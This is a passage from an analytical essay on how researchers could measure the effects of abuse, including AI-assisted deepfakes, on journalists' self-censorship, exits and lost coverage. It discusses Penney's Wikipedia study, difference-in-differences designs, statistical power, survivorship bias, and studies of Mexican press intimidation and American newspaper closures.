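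The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, used the study as evidence in its lawsuit against the NSA. Penney testified for the foundation without pay, and the Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to reply. Salzberg (2019) objected in *Salzberg Declaration* that Penney had simply assumed a single change in June 2013. He argued in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) that views peaked in April and started to fall in May, before Snowden's documents became public. The Boston Marathon bombing took place in April and could have sent many people to articles about terrorism. When views return to normal after such a peak, a model with a break in June can produce a significant drop that Snowden did not cause. Salzberg also pointed out that students read less Wikipedia in summer, and that Penney's figures can't separate the effect of the surveillance programme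 at issue in the lawsuit from the effects of other programmes that newspapers revealed.

Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, tested models with a break in March, April or May and concluded that June fitted best. He also argued that the four most privacy-sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, showed the predicted pattern of growth and sudden decline. But people might also read these articles after a bombing. For ammonium nitrate, Penney replaced the 138,363 views in April with 49,316, the average of March and May, and the pattern remained. Salzberg replied that such a replacement is appropriate only for errors, and that the April figure was real. Salzberg's argument is stronger, although he worked for the defendant and offered no model of his own.

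Penney's article counts also left out mobile phones, as Salzberg and The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) noted. Mobile views grew from about 12 to 32 per cent of the total during the study. If total readership had stayed constant, desktop views would have fallen by 23 per cent just because people switched devices. This gradual shift can't explain a sudden drop in June, but it could explain much of the decline afterwards. When Salzberg adjusted for mobile views and extended the data to 2018, he found no lasting decline. This fits an earlier study of Bing searches, cited by Penney, in which changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly". Wikipedia readers may well have been more cautious for a while, but the evidence for a permanent effect is weak.

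An interrupted time series for journalists would have similar problems. A researcher might count articles by women reporters before and after a new image tool appears and find a fall, but if an election campaign ended that same month, that could also explain it. The design works only if nothing else that affects the number of articles changes at the same time.

### Comparing two changes

A comparison group helps separate the effect of AI from other causes, because an election or a summer holiday affects both groups. Penney added groups of articles on less sensitive subjects, which readers had no reason to avoid. In June 2013, views of the 30 most sensitive terrorism articles fell by 26 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for articles on domestic security agencies and 2 per cent for articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and ports.

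Subtracting the fall in a comparison group from the fall in the sensitive articles gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the disclosures' effect. The estimated effect is a fall of about seven points when security agencies are the comparison and 24 when infrastructure is. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the estimate using security agencies became 18. He stresses that the falls in the comparison groups were not statistically significant. But the difference between a significant fall and a non-significant one may itself be due to chance, so it needs its own test.

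To find out what AI adds, researchers would need three groups of journalists. The table uses invented figures to show the average number of articles on sensitive subjects per reporter in the six months before and the six months after an attack, or in the same months for reporters who were not attacked.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked with AI | 12 | 7 | −5 |
| Attacked without AI | 11 | 8 | −3 |
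| Not attacked | 10 | 9 | −1 |

Compared with no abuse, an attack without AI reduced output by two articles (−3 − (−1)) and an attack with AI reduced it by four (−5 − (−1)). The added effect of AI is the difference between the two attacked groups, −5 − (−3), or a further loss of two articles. That last figure doesn't depend on the reporters who weren't attacked, so it would stay the same even if the abuse of their colleagues had frightened them too.

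Like any difference-in-differences estimate, this one assumes that the two attacked groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years. Salzberg objected that views of Penney's comparison articles had not followed the same path as views of the terrorism articles before June 2013. Even if the two attacked groups did move together in the past, the estimate can be wrong because attackers choose their methods. If they use deepfakes only against reporters they also plan to sue, the lawsuit's effect will look like AI's. Reporters may also attract attacks after an unusually busy period, as Dorota Wilk did after two articles on the same contract. Their output would then fall back to normal even if the attack had no effect.

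Mistakes about which reporters received AI-made abuse shrink the estimated effect of AI. Suppose that 30 per cent of the reporters in the first row had actually received ordinary abuse, and 20 per cent of those in the second had received AI-made abuse without knowing it. The average changes would then be −4.4 and −3.4, and the estimated effect of AI would be a loss of one article instead of two.

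### Sudden changes in tools or laws

In a natural experiment, something outside attackers' control decides who has access to the tools, so attackers' choices affect the results less. For example, when several countries banned Grok in January 2026, researchers could have compared reporters there with reporters in neighbouring countries. The comparison would also include attacks that happen only because a tool exists.

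Several things would make a comparison between countries that banned Grok and those that didn't unreliable. People in a country with a ban can use other nudify apps, and images made abroad still reach a reporter's readers. Governments also tend to act where abuse is worst or public anger greatest, so countries with bans already differed from the others. X limited the feature within about two weeks, leaving little time for any effect on published work. News coverage of the scandal may also have frightened reporters in countries with and without bans.

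Changes in the law usually last longer. Denmark has given people a right to their own likeness and voice, so researchers could follow Danish and Norwegian reporters for some years before and after the change. However, the law might do little against anonymous abusers abroad. It could also encourage victims to come forward, so that recorded abuse rose while actual abuse fell, which makes published articles a better outcome to measure than reported incidents. With only one country changing its law, the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened to Danish newspapers that year. Studying ten countries that passed laws in different years would be much more informative than studying a very large sample from one country.

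The dates when AI tools add different languages could provide another natural experiment. If a popular voice-cloning service added Slovak one year and Slovenian two years later, Slovak reporters would face easily made cloned recordings first, for reasons unrelated to their work. The comparison would fail if abusers already had another tool that handled both languages well.

### What the UN Women survey could detect

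A natural experiment takes years, but Posetti and colleagues already have answers about both AI and self-censorship from the same women. They could compare self-censorship among the roughly 61 women journalists who reported AI-assisted abuse with self-censorship among the other 253 who answered that question. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how large a difference it could detect with groups of this size.

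If about 45 per cent of both groups censored themselves on social media, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/61 + 1/253)) = 0.071

By convention, a study can reliably detect a gap if it has an 80 per cent chance of finding it statistically significant. The true gap must therefore be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to pass the significance test, and 0.84 more because chance makes the measured gap smaller than the true one in half of all samples. The standard error here is 7.1 percentage points, so the gap would have to be about 20 points, with about 61 per cent of the women who reported AI-assisted abuse censoring themselves, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

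The full group of 253 is probably the wrong comparison for measuring what AI adds, because some of those women had experienced no abuse. Excluding them would reduce the comparison group to about 204, but the smallest detectable gap would still be about 20 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of women who reported AI involvement.

If the true gap were ten points, which would be a serious effect, the survey would have only a 29 per cent chance of detecting it, so failing to find a gap would be poor evidence that AI makes no difference. A measured gap would have to be at least 14 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate a true gap of ten points by at least 40 per cent. The survey would need answers from about 1,240 women to detect a ten-point gap reliably, or about 780 if half of them had received AI-assisted abuse.

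These figures assume a random sample and correct answers. Suppose again that women recognise AI-made abuse half the time and that one in twenty of the other women wrongly blames AI. These errors would mix the two groups and shrink the measured gap to about 63 per cent of the true one, so the true gap would have to be 32 points for the survey to detect it reliably.

### What share of self-censorship would AI explain?

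A large gap between two groups can still explain little of the total if one group is small. Epidemiologists calculate the attributable fraction, which is the share of all cases that would disappear if nobody had the exposure:

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

Here *p* is the share of people exposed and *RR* is the risk ratio, meaning the rate among exposed people divided by the rate among the others. The smallest gap that the UN Women survey could reliably detect is 61 per cent of exposed women censoring themselves on social media, against 41 per cent of the others. This gives a risk ratio of 0.61 / 0.41, or 1.49. If AI caused all of the gap, then with 19.4 per cent of the women exposed, the attributable fraction is 9 per cent. Among 1,000 women, 449 would censor themselves, compared with 410 without AI, so AI would be responsible for 39 of them.

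The table shows the result under other assumptions. The first row uses the share of women journalists who reported deepfakes or manipulated images, the second uses the share who suspected AI in any form, and the third uses the 32 per cent that would result from the recognition errors just described.

| Share exposed | RR = 1.5 | RR = 2 | RR = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 19.4% | 9% | 16% | 28% |
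| 32% | 14% | 24% | 39% |

In every cell, most of the self-censorship has some other cause. But the formula can understate the role of AI because it leaves out attacks that happened only because AI made them easy. In the invented country at the start of this section, it would attribute 27 per cent of the dropped stories to AI, when the true share was 51 per cent. It also counts a reporter who stays silent because of a deepfake of a colleague as unexposed, which makes the risk ratio too small.

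Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100 per cent. If a reporter would have withstood either a deepfake or a lawsuit alone but gave in when she faced both, removing either one would have kept her working, so she counts towards both fractions. Even if lawsuits explain 70 per cent of self-censorship, AI could therefore explain more than 30 per cent.

### Doubts about assuming a chilling effect

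Some legal scholars would question whether this kind of calculation can ever be precise enough to use. In *Speech, intent, and the chilling effect* (2013), Leslie Kendrick examined American rules that make legal protection depend on the speaker's state of mind. For example, a newspaper that prints a falsehood about a public official is liable only if it knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Courts justify such rules by saying that stricter ones would chill true speech. Kendrick calls the difficulties with this argument "intractable", because it depends on predicting what speakers would do in circumstances that never occurred, and choosing a remedy requires more such predictions.

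Kendrick objects to deriving a precise rule from a vague worry about chilling effects. She doesn't deny that these effects exist, and she thinks it would be wrong to dismiss people's fears only because nobody can measure them. By her reasoning, evidence that AI has some chilling effect isn't enough for a legislator to decide whether to ban nudify apps, force platforms to remove images faster or pay for newsroom security. The legislator would also need to know how much reporting each measure would bring back.

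Penney presented his Wikipedia study as a response to such doubts, but the argument with Salzberg shows that measurements can be disputed as much as assumptions. In his later work, Penney calls the usual account, in which people fall silent for fear of punishment, "narrow and empirically weak". He emphasises conformity instead, which makes it harder to separate causes because a reporter who drifts towards safer subjects is difficult to distinguish from one whose interests have changed.

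Another, more practical reply to Kendrick is that the more a decision burdens people, the more precise the evidence for it needs to be. A law that restricts speech should require good evidence of its benefits, but an editor needs hardly any to assign a colleague to screen a reporter's inbox.

Another reason not to assume a chilling effect is that abuse makes some people more determined. Several studies show signs of this. Wang and colleagues measured 13 women journalists' pauses on Twitter, and some of the women did not seem to slow down after hostile threads. More women journalists reported taking legal action in the second UN survey than in the first, although that may reflect worse abuse as much as greater resolve. In Penney's data, the Hamas article drew its largest audience a year after Snowden's disclosures. Penney suggests that people's wish to understand the war overrode their fear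 of surveillance, or that the war brought in new readers who had never worried about being watched. A reporter with an important story may have a similarly strong reason to carry on.

Averages can hide the effect of intimidation when some reporters respond by writing more. Suppose that after attacks on 100 reporters, 30 write two fewer articles each on sensitive subjects, 20 write three more each, and the rest don't change. The average stays the same. But if the 30 work in towns with one newspaper and the 20 work in the capital, those towns have lost coverage that nobody else will provide. Researchers should therefore report how many journalists cut back and how many did more, as well as the average. AI could also change these numbers without changing the average, for example if fake nudes drive some women away from a subject and make others angry enough to pursue it.

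## How many journalists leave because of abuse?

Reporters who leave are harder to count than reporters who write less, because surveys mostly reach working journalists. The most direct figures come from UNESCO's 2020 survey. According to ICFJ, 4 per cent of the women said online violence had led them to quit a job, and 2 per cent had abandoned journalism altogether. Far more journalists say they have thought about leaving, but surveys rarely establish how many left or whether abuse was the reason. All these figures cover abuse in general, not AI-made abuse specifically.

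### Ways of leaving

What the public loses depends on what a journalist leaves, and it may lose little when a journalist leaves social media. In the 2020 survey, 38 per cent of the women had made themselves less visible, for example by asking to come off air or using pseudonyms online. For a broadcaster, coming off air can amount to giving up the job. Peltz and Rees (2026), in *Strapazierter Journalismus* ("Journalism under strain"), quote a German presenter who has almost entirely stopped presenting, partly out of fear of hostility. The presenter's employer may not have recorded this as a departure.

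A reporter who gives up a subject keeps her job, so the loss shows only in what she writes about. A journalist who flees abroad may go on reporting, but she can no longer attend court or meet a nervous source in person in her own country. Ferrier (2018) notes in *Attacks and Harassment*, a report for the International Women's Media Foundation, that some women have had to go into exile, but doesn't say how many.

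Other people sometimes push journalists towards leaving. After going to the police, for example, some women in the UN Women survey felt that they ought to move into less visible roles or take leave from their careers.

### What the surveys found

Michelle Ferrier runs TrollBusters, a support service for women journalists facing online abuse. Her survey in early 2018 reached 597 women through professional networks, in English only. Peltz and Rees questioned 383 male and female journalists in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. A British survey by the network Women in Journalism and the newspaper publisher Reach had 403 respondents, according to *Three quarters of women journalists experience threat to their safety*, an article on the trade site journalism.co.uk.

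| What respondents reported | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Missed work because of online violence | 11% | Women journalists in 125 countries, 2020 |
| Quit a job because of it | 4% | Same |
| Left journalism because of it | 2% | Same |
| Thought about leaving the profession because of attacks | 29% | 451 women who had experienced threats, harassment or attacks, 2018 |
| Considered asking for a transfer or a different subject | 17% | Same |
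| Asked for one | 6% | Same |
| Considered leaving the industry | Almost 20% | 403 women journalists, Britain |
| Had ever thought about leaving the profession, for any reason | 39% | 383 journalists, Germany, 2025–26 |

If the 2020 percentages are shares of all 714 women in the sample, as the self-censorship figure was, about 79 women had missed work, 29 had quit a job and 14 had left journalism. "Missing work" could mean a morning off or six months off. Posetti and colleagues have published no comparable figures from the 2025 survey, but they report that 25 per cent of 344 women journalists had been diagnosed with or treated for anxiety or depression connected to online violence, and 13 per cent had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. Many of these women presumably missed work too.

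The survey was of journalists, so it probably missed most of the women who had left the profession. Of the 14 who answered, some may have come back to journalism and others may have stayed on a mailing list. If former journalists were half as likely as working ones to receive and answer the survey, the 14 would represent 28, and the share who had left would be 4 per cent instead of 2. If they were a tenth as likely, the 14 would represent 140, and the share would be 17 per cent. Nobody knows how likely they were, so the published 2 per cent is better read as a minimum.

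### Thinking about it and doing it

The best-known figure on exit is the 29 per cent in Ferrier's survey who said they had thought about leaving at some point. Her text describes this as a share of all respondents, but the chart shows that only the 451 women who had already experienced some form of attack, online or in person, answered the question. That makes about 131 women, or 22 per cent of all 597. A web page about the International Women's Media Foundation's *Attacks and Harassment* overstated this as "one-third of female journalists envision leaving the profession", and Vialle repeats the one-third in her report for the European Federation of Journalists. Having thought about leaving is also much weaker than planning to leave.

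In Ferrier's survey, 17 per cent of the women had considered asking for a transfer or a different subject and 6 per cent had asked, so roughly one in three went ahead. If the same were true of leaving the profession, about 10 per cent would have left, out of the 29 per cent who had considered it. Quitting is a much bigger step than changing subject, so the true ratio is probably lower. But the women who did quit were the least likely to see the questionnaire, so the survey may undercount them.

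The German figure shows how common thoughts of leaving are for any reason. Peltz and Rees asked about leaving in a set of questions on working conditions, and did not mention abuse. Agreement was higher among journalists who reported more pressure from staff cuts, money and job insecurity. The correlation was 0.37, so differences in this pressure go with about 14 per cent of the variation in the answers. Asked to compare the two burdens, 79.5 per cent of respondents said that hostility restricted their work less than structural changes did, or not at all. Fifteen per cent had ruled out subjects for fear of hostility, while 37.5 per cent had avoided subjects because they had too much work.

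These results can't represent German journalism, because only 383 of the 2,868 journalists the survey reached finished it. They still make the 29 per cent hard to interpret. Ferrier asked only women who had experienced attacks, so her figure can't show how many other women in the same newsrooms had also thought about leaving because of pay, hours or a bad editor. The British "almost a fifth" has the same problem, and the article doesn't give the wording of the question.

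Abuse and working conditions can combine to make a journalist leave, as they did for one of Ferrier's interviewees. Ada (not her real name) wrote a weekly column for a newspaper in the American South and received racist abuse for 11 years. When she reported an emailed rape threat to her bosses, they told her not to worry about the emails, and later suggested that she become a reporter instead. She quit. Ada blames the newspaper's response at least as much as the emails, and she might have stayed with better support. Her departure therefore counts towards both abuse and working conditions, just as self-censorship counts towards both a deepfake and a lawsuit when it needed both.

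### Has AI-assisted abuse driven anyone out?

No survey or monitoring report seems to identify a journalist who left because of AI-assisted abuse. The woman who told Posetti and colleagues that she had resigned did not mention AI in the testimony they quote. Salomé Saqué, a French journalist who receives daily insults and rape threats, announced a "media break", but Vialle does not connect it with AI either. MFRR says that gender-based violence leads women to leave the profession, but does not say how many.

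The best-documented targets of AI-made fakes have stayed in journalism. Dinko Gruhonjić was still a journalist and university teacher in Serbia when Vialle's report appeared in November 2025, more than a year after a manipulated video led to death threats against him. Karen Davila, a Philippine broadcaster who is still on television, told UN Women that she had seen fake videos of herself selling dubious health products and fighting with politicians. Bots had already posted tens of thousands of abusive comments an hour on her accounts in 2016, after she moderated a presidential debate.

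These cases are weak evidence that AI-assisted abuse doesn't drive journalists out. Reporters and UN agencies look for interviewees who are well known and willing to discuss the abuse, so they would probably miss a 26-year-old who left a regional paper after a fake nude. The technology is also recent, and someone who received her first deepfake in January 2026 may still be working out her notice or looking for another job.

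### Survivorship bias

Surveys of working journalists can understate the harm done by abuse because they leave out people who have quit, a problem called survivorship bias. Suppose that 240 of 1,000 reporters (24 per cent) censor themselves because of abuse, and 100 of those 240 then leave journalism while everyone else stays. A new survey of the remaining 900 finds 140 who censor themselves, or 16 per cent. Self-censorship seems to have fallen by a third, although nobody's situation has improved and the public has lost 100 reporters.

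The size of the error depends on how many journalists leave. If only 20 of the 240 had left, the second survey would have found 22 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. So even researchers who care only about self-censorship need to know the exit rate to judge how far to trust their surveys.

Survivorship may also explain part of an age difference in Ferrier's results. Among women under 40 who had experienced attacks, 36 per cent had thought about leaving, compared with 18 per cent of those aged 40 and over. (Her text gives the younger group as 18 to 29, but her chart has 18 to 39.) A woman who left at 35 can't answer a survey as a 45-year-old journalist, so the older group consists of those who stayed. Younger women may well also face worse abuse or have less to lose by changing careers.

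The same thing happens when journalists change posts within the profession. A German journalist told Peltz and Rees about facing heavy abuse, including physical attacks, while in charge of local coverage. The situation became much better after the journalist moved to another job four years ago. Asked about the past 12 months, this journalist might report very little abuse. A researcher who compared people's current posts with their current abuse would conclude that the new post is safe, without knowing that abuse may have been a reason for taking it.

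### Following people instead of asking once

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can record who left between one round and the next. But people who leave journalism are also likely to stop answering questionnaires about it. If 50 of 1,000 members don't reply in the second year and the researchers drop them from the analysis, the panel has the same bias as an ordinary survey.

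Researchers can also use other records to track who leaves. In France, journalists have to renew their press cards every year, so a lapsed card may mean that its holder has left the profession. With consent, researchers could ask journalists about abuse once and then check the register annually, without needing further replies. Staff lists on newspapers' websites, saved at regular intervals, would show who had left a newsroom or moved from politics to sport, and employers' records would add exact dates. None of these work well for freelancers, who made up about half of Ferrier's respondents. Freelancers leave by taking fewer commissions until there are none, so researchers would have to choose a cut-off, such as a year without a published article.

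Finding out why Dorota Wilk, the invented reporter, left her paper eight months after the attack requires interviewing her, and preferably also people who left the same paper without having received abuse. Asking for the order of events would work better than asking for a reason, because people simplify their reasons afterwards. The interviewer could ask when she first looked at job adverts, what had happened that week, and what would have persuaded her to stay.

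### Comparing departure rates

Researchers who have the dates of attacks and departures can calculate a hazard ratio, which is the hazard for abused reporters divided by the hazard for other reporters. The hazard is the rate at which people leave during a short period, such as a month, among those who had not left before it began. A ratio of 1 means that the two groups leave at the same rate, and a ratio of 2 means that abused reporters leave at twice the rate of the others.

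Layoffs can distort this comparison if abused reporters happen to work at papers that are cutting staff. The invented figures below show one year at two kinds of newspaper. Over a period this short, the ratio of the shares who left is nearly the same as the hazard ratio.

| Newspapers | Abused reporters who left | Other reporters who left | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With layoffs | 18 of 120 (15%) | 28 of 280 (10%) | 1.5 |
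| Without layoffs | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 26 of 520 (5%) | 1.5 |
| All | 24 of 200 (12%) | 54 of 800 (6.75%) | 1.8 |

The bottom row overstates the effect of abuse, because 60 per cent of the abused reporters worked at papers with layoffs, compared with 35 per cent of the others. After adjusting for layoffs, abused reporters were 1.5 times as likely to leave as the others. Of the 24 abused reporters who left, 16 would have left without the abuse, so abuse caused eight of the 78 departures.

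Real newsrooms differ in more ways than this, so researchers usually fit a model that handles several causes at once:

hazard at time *t* = baseline hazard at time *t* × e^(*b* × abused + *c* × layoffs)

"Abused" and "layoffs" are 1 if they apply to a reporter and 0 if they don't. The hazard ratio for abuse, with layoffs held constant, is e^*b*, and a *b* of 0.405 gives the 1.5 in the table. The model can also include age, pay and subject.

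"Layoffs" should mean that the paper was cutting staff, not that a particular reporter lost her job. An employer may lay off a reporter because the abuse has made her seem like trouble, and the layoff is then part of the effect of the abuse. Of the 207 women in Ferrier's survey who had reported an incident to management, 14 per cent said they had suffered professional retaliation, such as losing privileges or a promotion.

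Researchers also have to count each reporter as not abused until the day of the first attack, and as abused from then on. If they instead sorted reporters by whether they had ever been abused, the abused group would include many long-serving reporters, because someone who stays for 20 years has far more time to be attacked than someone who leaves after one. Abuse would then seem to keep people in journalism.

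### Has anyone done this?

No one seems to have published a study that follows journalists over time and compares the departure rates of those who received abuse with the rest. The nearest claim is in *The press covers everyone's abuses of power*, a column in the Philippine newspaper Daily Guardian. It reports that researchers for WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, found that harassment directly increases the likelihood of leaving the industry. Much of that harassment is between colleagues in newsrooms. If the researchers surveyed only people still working in news, the finding is about intending to leave rather than actually leaving.

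The UN surveys were almost a panel study, because some women answered both. Posetti and colleagues could try to find out what happened to the 2020 participants who agreed to take part in later research but never replied. Some will have ignored the email, and some will have left journalism. Checking for recent bylines would distinguish many of these cases within a few weeks.

Another possible starting point is *A clear and present danger to democracy* (2026), a survey of threats against a representative sample of 1,600 journalists in the United States. Whether following a group of that size would be enough depends on how many of them leave. The number of departures needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a given hazard ratio (*HR*) is:

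departures = 7.84 / (*p*(1 − *p*) × (ln *HR*)²)

Here *p* is the share of reporters who received abuse, ln is the natural logarithm, and 7.84 is the square of 2.8, the number of standard errors a study needs to have that chance. If a fifth of reporters received abuse and the true ratio is 1.5, the study needs about 300 departures. At the rate in the table above, 1,600 journalists would produce that many in two and a half years.

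Measuring what AI adds to the effect of abuse would take far more people. If a fifth of the abused reporters had received AI-made abuse and left at 1.5 times the rate of the other abused reporters, the study would again need about 300 departures, but all among abused reporters. A group of 1,600 would contain only 320 abused reporters, and nearly all of them would have to leave to reach that number. Only a national register, or several combined, would be large enough.

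### People who never start

Abuse can also reduce the number of reporters by putting people off before they begin. KRIK, an investigative outlet in Serbia, tells job candidates about the worst threats during interviews, and its social media editor told Vialle that it had "lost a few good candidates" as a result. Records of departures would not include these people. UN Women writes of a "potential chilling effect" on women pursuing careers in journalism, but gives no figure.

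KRIK's practice of telling candidates about the risks also makes its exit rate hard to compare with other newsrooms'. Candidates who would have quit after the first death threat withdraw at the interview instead, so an outlet that is honest about the risks should have fewer resignations and more lost applicants than one that hides them. Counting only resignations would make the honest outlet look better at protecting its journalists.

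Outlets could record how many candidates withdraw before and after the safety talk. Journalism schools could ask new students which jobs they want, ask again at graduation, and check five years later what they do. In an invented example, 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men want to cover politics when they arrive, and 35 women and 50 men still do at graduation. The gap of 15 would show that something discourages women more than men, but the cause could as easily be lecturers or internships as abuse. A scenario experiment could test abuse separately by asking students whether they would apply for a reporting job, after telling a random half about a deepfake attack on the previous reporter. Some students in the other half would think of such attacks anyway, so the experiment could understate the effect.

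## How can lost reporting, and its cost to the public, be measured?

When a reporter quits or drops a subject out of fear, the public loses only the reporting that no other journalist does. To measure this loss, researchers must estimate how much coverage disappeared and what happened as a result. They have studied missing coverage mainly in Mexico, where drug gangs and officials attack journalists, and its effects on the public mainly in American towns and congressional districts with little local news. None of these studies deals with AI-assisted abuse, so they give only a rough idea of the harm it might do.

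### What to count

The most obvious measure is the number of stories on sensitive subjects per reporter. Researchers have to define the subjects beforehand, because otherwise they could pick ones where coverage happens to have fallen. For *Financing dies in darkness?*, a study of American newspaper closures, Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) searched the newspapers' archives for articles containing "budget" together with "government", "city council" or "mayor". Anyone can repeat such a search, but it counts a rewritten press release the same as a three-month investigation.

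Counting articles per reporter helps to separate the effect of reporters leaving from that of self-censorship. Suppose that Dorota Wilk's paper, where articles on public contracts fell from 24 a year to 15 after the attack on her, also shrank from 12 reporters to 10. Output would have fallen from 2 articles per reporter to 1.5. At the old rate, 10 reporters would have written 20 articles, so four of the nine missing articles come from the smaller staff and five from the remaining reporters writing less about contracts. The per-reporter figure alone would leave out the four lost to the smaller staff.

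Another measure is the share of coverage that a subject gets, but this can stay steady even when much reporting is lost. In the papers that Gao and colleagues studied, articles about local government budgets fell from about 150 a year to 130 in the year before the closure and 80 in the year of the closure. Articles about football, which had averaged about 750 a year, fell in a similar proportion. The balance between the two subjects therefore hardly changed, although readers got only about half as many articles on how their town spent its money. A steady share is still a clue to the cause, since fear would be expected to reduce articles about the mayor but not those about football.

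Counting articles by byline can make a reporter who is still working appear to have stopped. Dorff, Henry and Ley, in *How Violence Against Journalists Affects the News*, describe how the Mexican newspaper Reforma omits the reporter's name when a crime story could put the reporter in danger. They found that stories without a name tended to contain more detail about the criminals involved. A count of named bylines would therefore miss Reforma's riskiest work.

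Abandoned investigations are the hardest to count. Some may leave a trace in the logs that many authorities keep of requests for public documents. Most requests that lead to no article have an innocent explanation, so only a change in the share of requests that lead to one is informative. If 40 of 100 requests from a newsroom normally lead to an article within a year, and only 25 do after an attack, the newsroom has probably given up on some investigations. This method would still miss reporters who stop requesting documents.

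All these measures are unreliable if researchers track reporters instead of subjects, because colleagues may continue a story after its original reporter stops. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, scores of reporters took up the corruption investigation that Daphne Caruana Galizia had begun in Malta before her murder. Coverage of her subject grew after her death. Wilk can't expect the same response, because few people outside her city will hear about the invoices. Researchers can check whether others have taken up her story by counting every article on the contracts, whoever wrote it and wherever it appeared.

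### Coverage after threats and attacks

Even a full count of articles doesn't show how many there should have been. *Don't Read All About It* (Lucas, Marshall and Riaz, 2020) gets around this by comparing the number of homicides in each Mexican municipality with the number of reported incidents of violence between drug gangs, for each year from 2000 to 2010. The homicide figures come from coroners' reports, which exist whether or not a newspaper covers the death. The incident figures come from newspapers and government websites.

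On average, each additional homicide was associated with 0.25 additional reports. Lucas and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences design to compare municipalities that a gang had entered with those that no gang had entered yet. After a gang arrived, the number of additional reports per homicide fell by almost 0.10, or about 40 per cent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 70 per cent.

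A simple count of articles would have given the opposite result for most places. In the same analysis, a gang's arrival was associated with about two more reports a year before homicides were taken into account, presumably because there was now gang violence to report. Researchers can see the effect of intimidation only by comparing coverage with events. In Wilk's city, the public register of contracts could serve the same purpose as the coroners' reports. Researchers could use it to find what share of the contracts awarded without competition any outlet had written about, before and after the attack.

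Lucas and colleagues tracked the gangs' movements through Google News, which is a weakness of the study. If a gang silenced the local press as soon as it arrived, its arrival might be missing from the data. Some silenced places would then be in the comparison group, and the study would underestimate the effect.

Lucas and colleagues also surveyed 1,153 local newspapers and radio stations in 2018. Among newspapers, 34 per cent said that people connected to organised crime asked them at least once a year to change or drop a story. A list experiment, which conceals individual answers, gave an estimate of 27 per cent for the past year, so editors do not seem to have been hiding this pressure. Of the outlets surveyed, 81 per cent said they reported very carefully to avoid antagonising criminals, and 60 per cent said the same about the government.

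*Strategic Allies and the Survival of Critical Media under Repressive Conditions* (Salazar, 2019) classified 1,217 front-page headlines from 62 local Mexican newspapers between 2011 and 2013 and found that 14 per cent criticised the state government. Each additional recorded attack on a journalist by officials in a state was associated with 3.9 to 7.7 per cent fewer critical headlines that year. At the upper end, this would lower the share from 14 per cent to about 13.

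The sample is small, with about 13 headlines per state per year, of which about two were critical, and the final analysis uses only 74 state-years. Salazar also used a looser significance threshold than usual. Because the study compares whole states, long-standing differences between them could explain part of the pattern. But critical newspapers probably attract more attacks, which would hide some of the effect.

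In Salazar's predictions, attacks reduce critical headlines more where there are more human rights organisations, although Salazar concludes that these organisations soften the effect. As attacks rise from none to 16, the predicted share of critical headlines falls from 39 to 6 per cent in a state with the most such organisations, and from 11 to 5.8 per cent in a state with the fewest.

Reporters can also keep covering a subject but give fewer details. Dorff, Henry and Ley collected more than 8,000 crime stories that Reforma published between 2006 and 2016 and measured how often they named the people involved. The stories became less specific when attacks on journalists increased and more specific when the general homicide rate increased. Dorff and colleagues argue that reporters respond to direct threats to themselves while still trying to inform readers about worsening violence. Counting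 articles would not reveal these changes in specificity. The researchers' interviewees also said that Reforma sends reporters who have become too exposed to cover other kinds of news, a loss of expertise that an archive search could easily miss.

Murder is the most extreme attack on a journalist. In an analysis on VoxDev, a site about development economics, researchers compared the online output of news outlets before and after one of their journalists was killed with that of outlets that had not yet lost anyone. Over the next ten months, the affected outlets published about 240 fewer posts a month, from an average of about 850. The decline covered all subjects, not only crime. Fear may explain part of it, but a small outlet that loses a colleague also has less capacity, and people who are grieving or dealing with the police write less about everything.

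All four studies deal with violence, or the threat of it, from people who could carry it out. A fake nude or a cloned voice might have a much smaller effect on what a newspaper prints. No one seems to have published a similar study of online abuse, with or without AI. Researchers could do one with existing methods if they had the dates of the attacks and a list of events that the targets would normally have covered.

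### When a newspaper closes

Gao and colleagues measured the cost of lost reporting through the interest local governments pay. American towns and counties borrow by selling bonds, and lenders want a higher return, or yield, if they think a government is wasteful or hard to monitor. The researchers identified 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015 and compared yields from three years after the closure with yields before then.

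Yields on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points (0.055 percentage points), and yields on bonds that a government repays from a particular project's income rose by 10.6. Ten extra basis points on an average issue of $65 million cost $650,000 over about ten years. The study's summary gives this figure for the whole range of 5 to 11 basis points, but an increase of 5.5 would cost only about $360,000.

The obvious objection is that a declining town may lose both its newspaper and its good credit. Gao and colleagues tested this in three ways:

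- They compared each county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper. Yields rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county that lost one.
- They separated counties that had few newspapers from those that had many. Yields rose by 10.3 basis points in the first group and did not change significantly in the second.
- They used the spread of Craigslist, a website for free classified adverts, which took away newspapers' income at different times in different places. Its arrival raised the chance of a closure by about ten percentage points, and the closures it caused raised yields by four to six basis points.

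The third test may not isolate the effect of newspaper closures, because Craigslist also took income from newspapers that survived. If their newsrooms shrank, weaker reporting there could have raised yields too. Still, the tests together make it hard to attribute the whole effect to local decline. The second test also supports the idea that colleagues and rivals can replace lost reporting, but only where some remain.

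After a newspaper closed, local governments also employed about four more people per 1,000 residents, and their deficits grew by about $53 per resident. Gao and colleagues see this as inefficiency, although some of the new employees may have been teachers or nurses whom residents wanted.

Rebuild Local News' *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* extrapolates from these results. The group campaigns for local journalism. Its estimate depends on how well an average from 204 counties applies to other places, and it does not measure the cost of intimidation.

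### Less coverage of members of Congress

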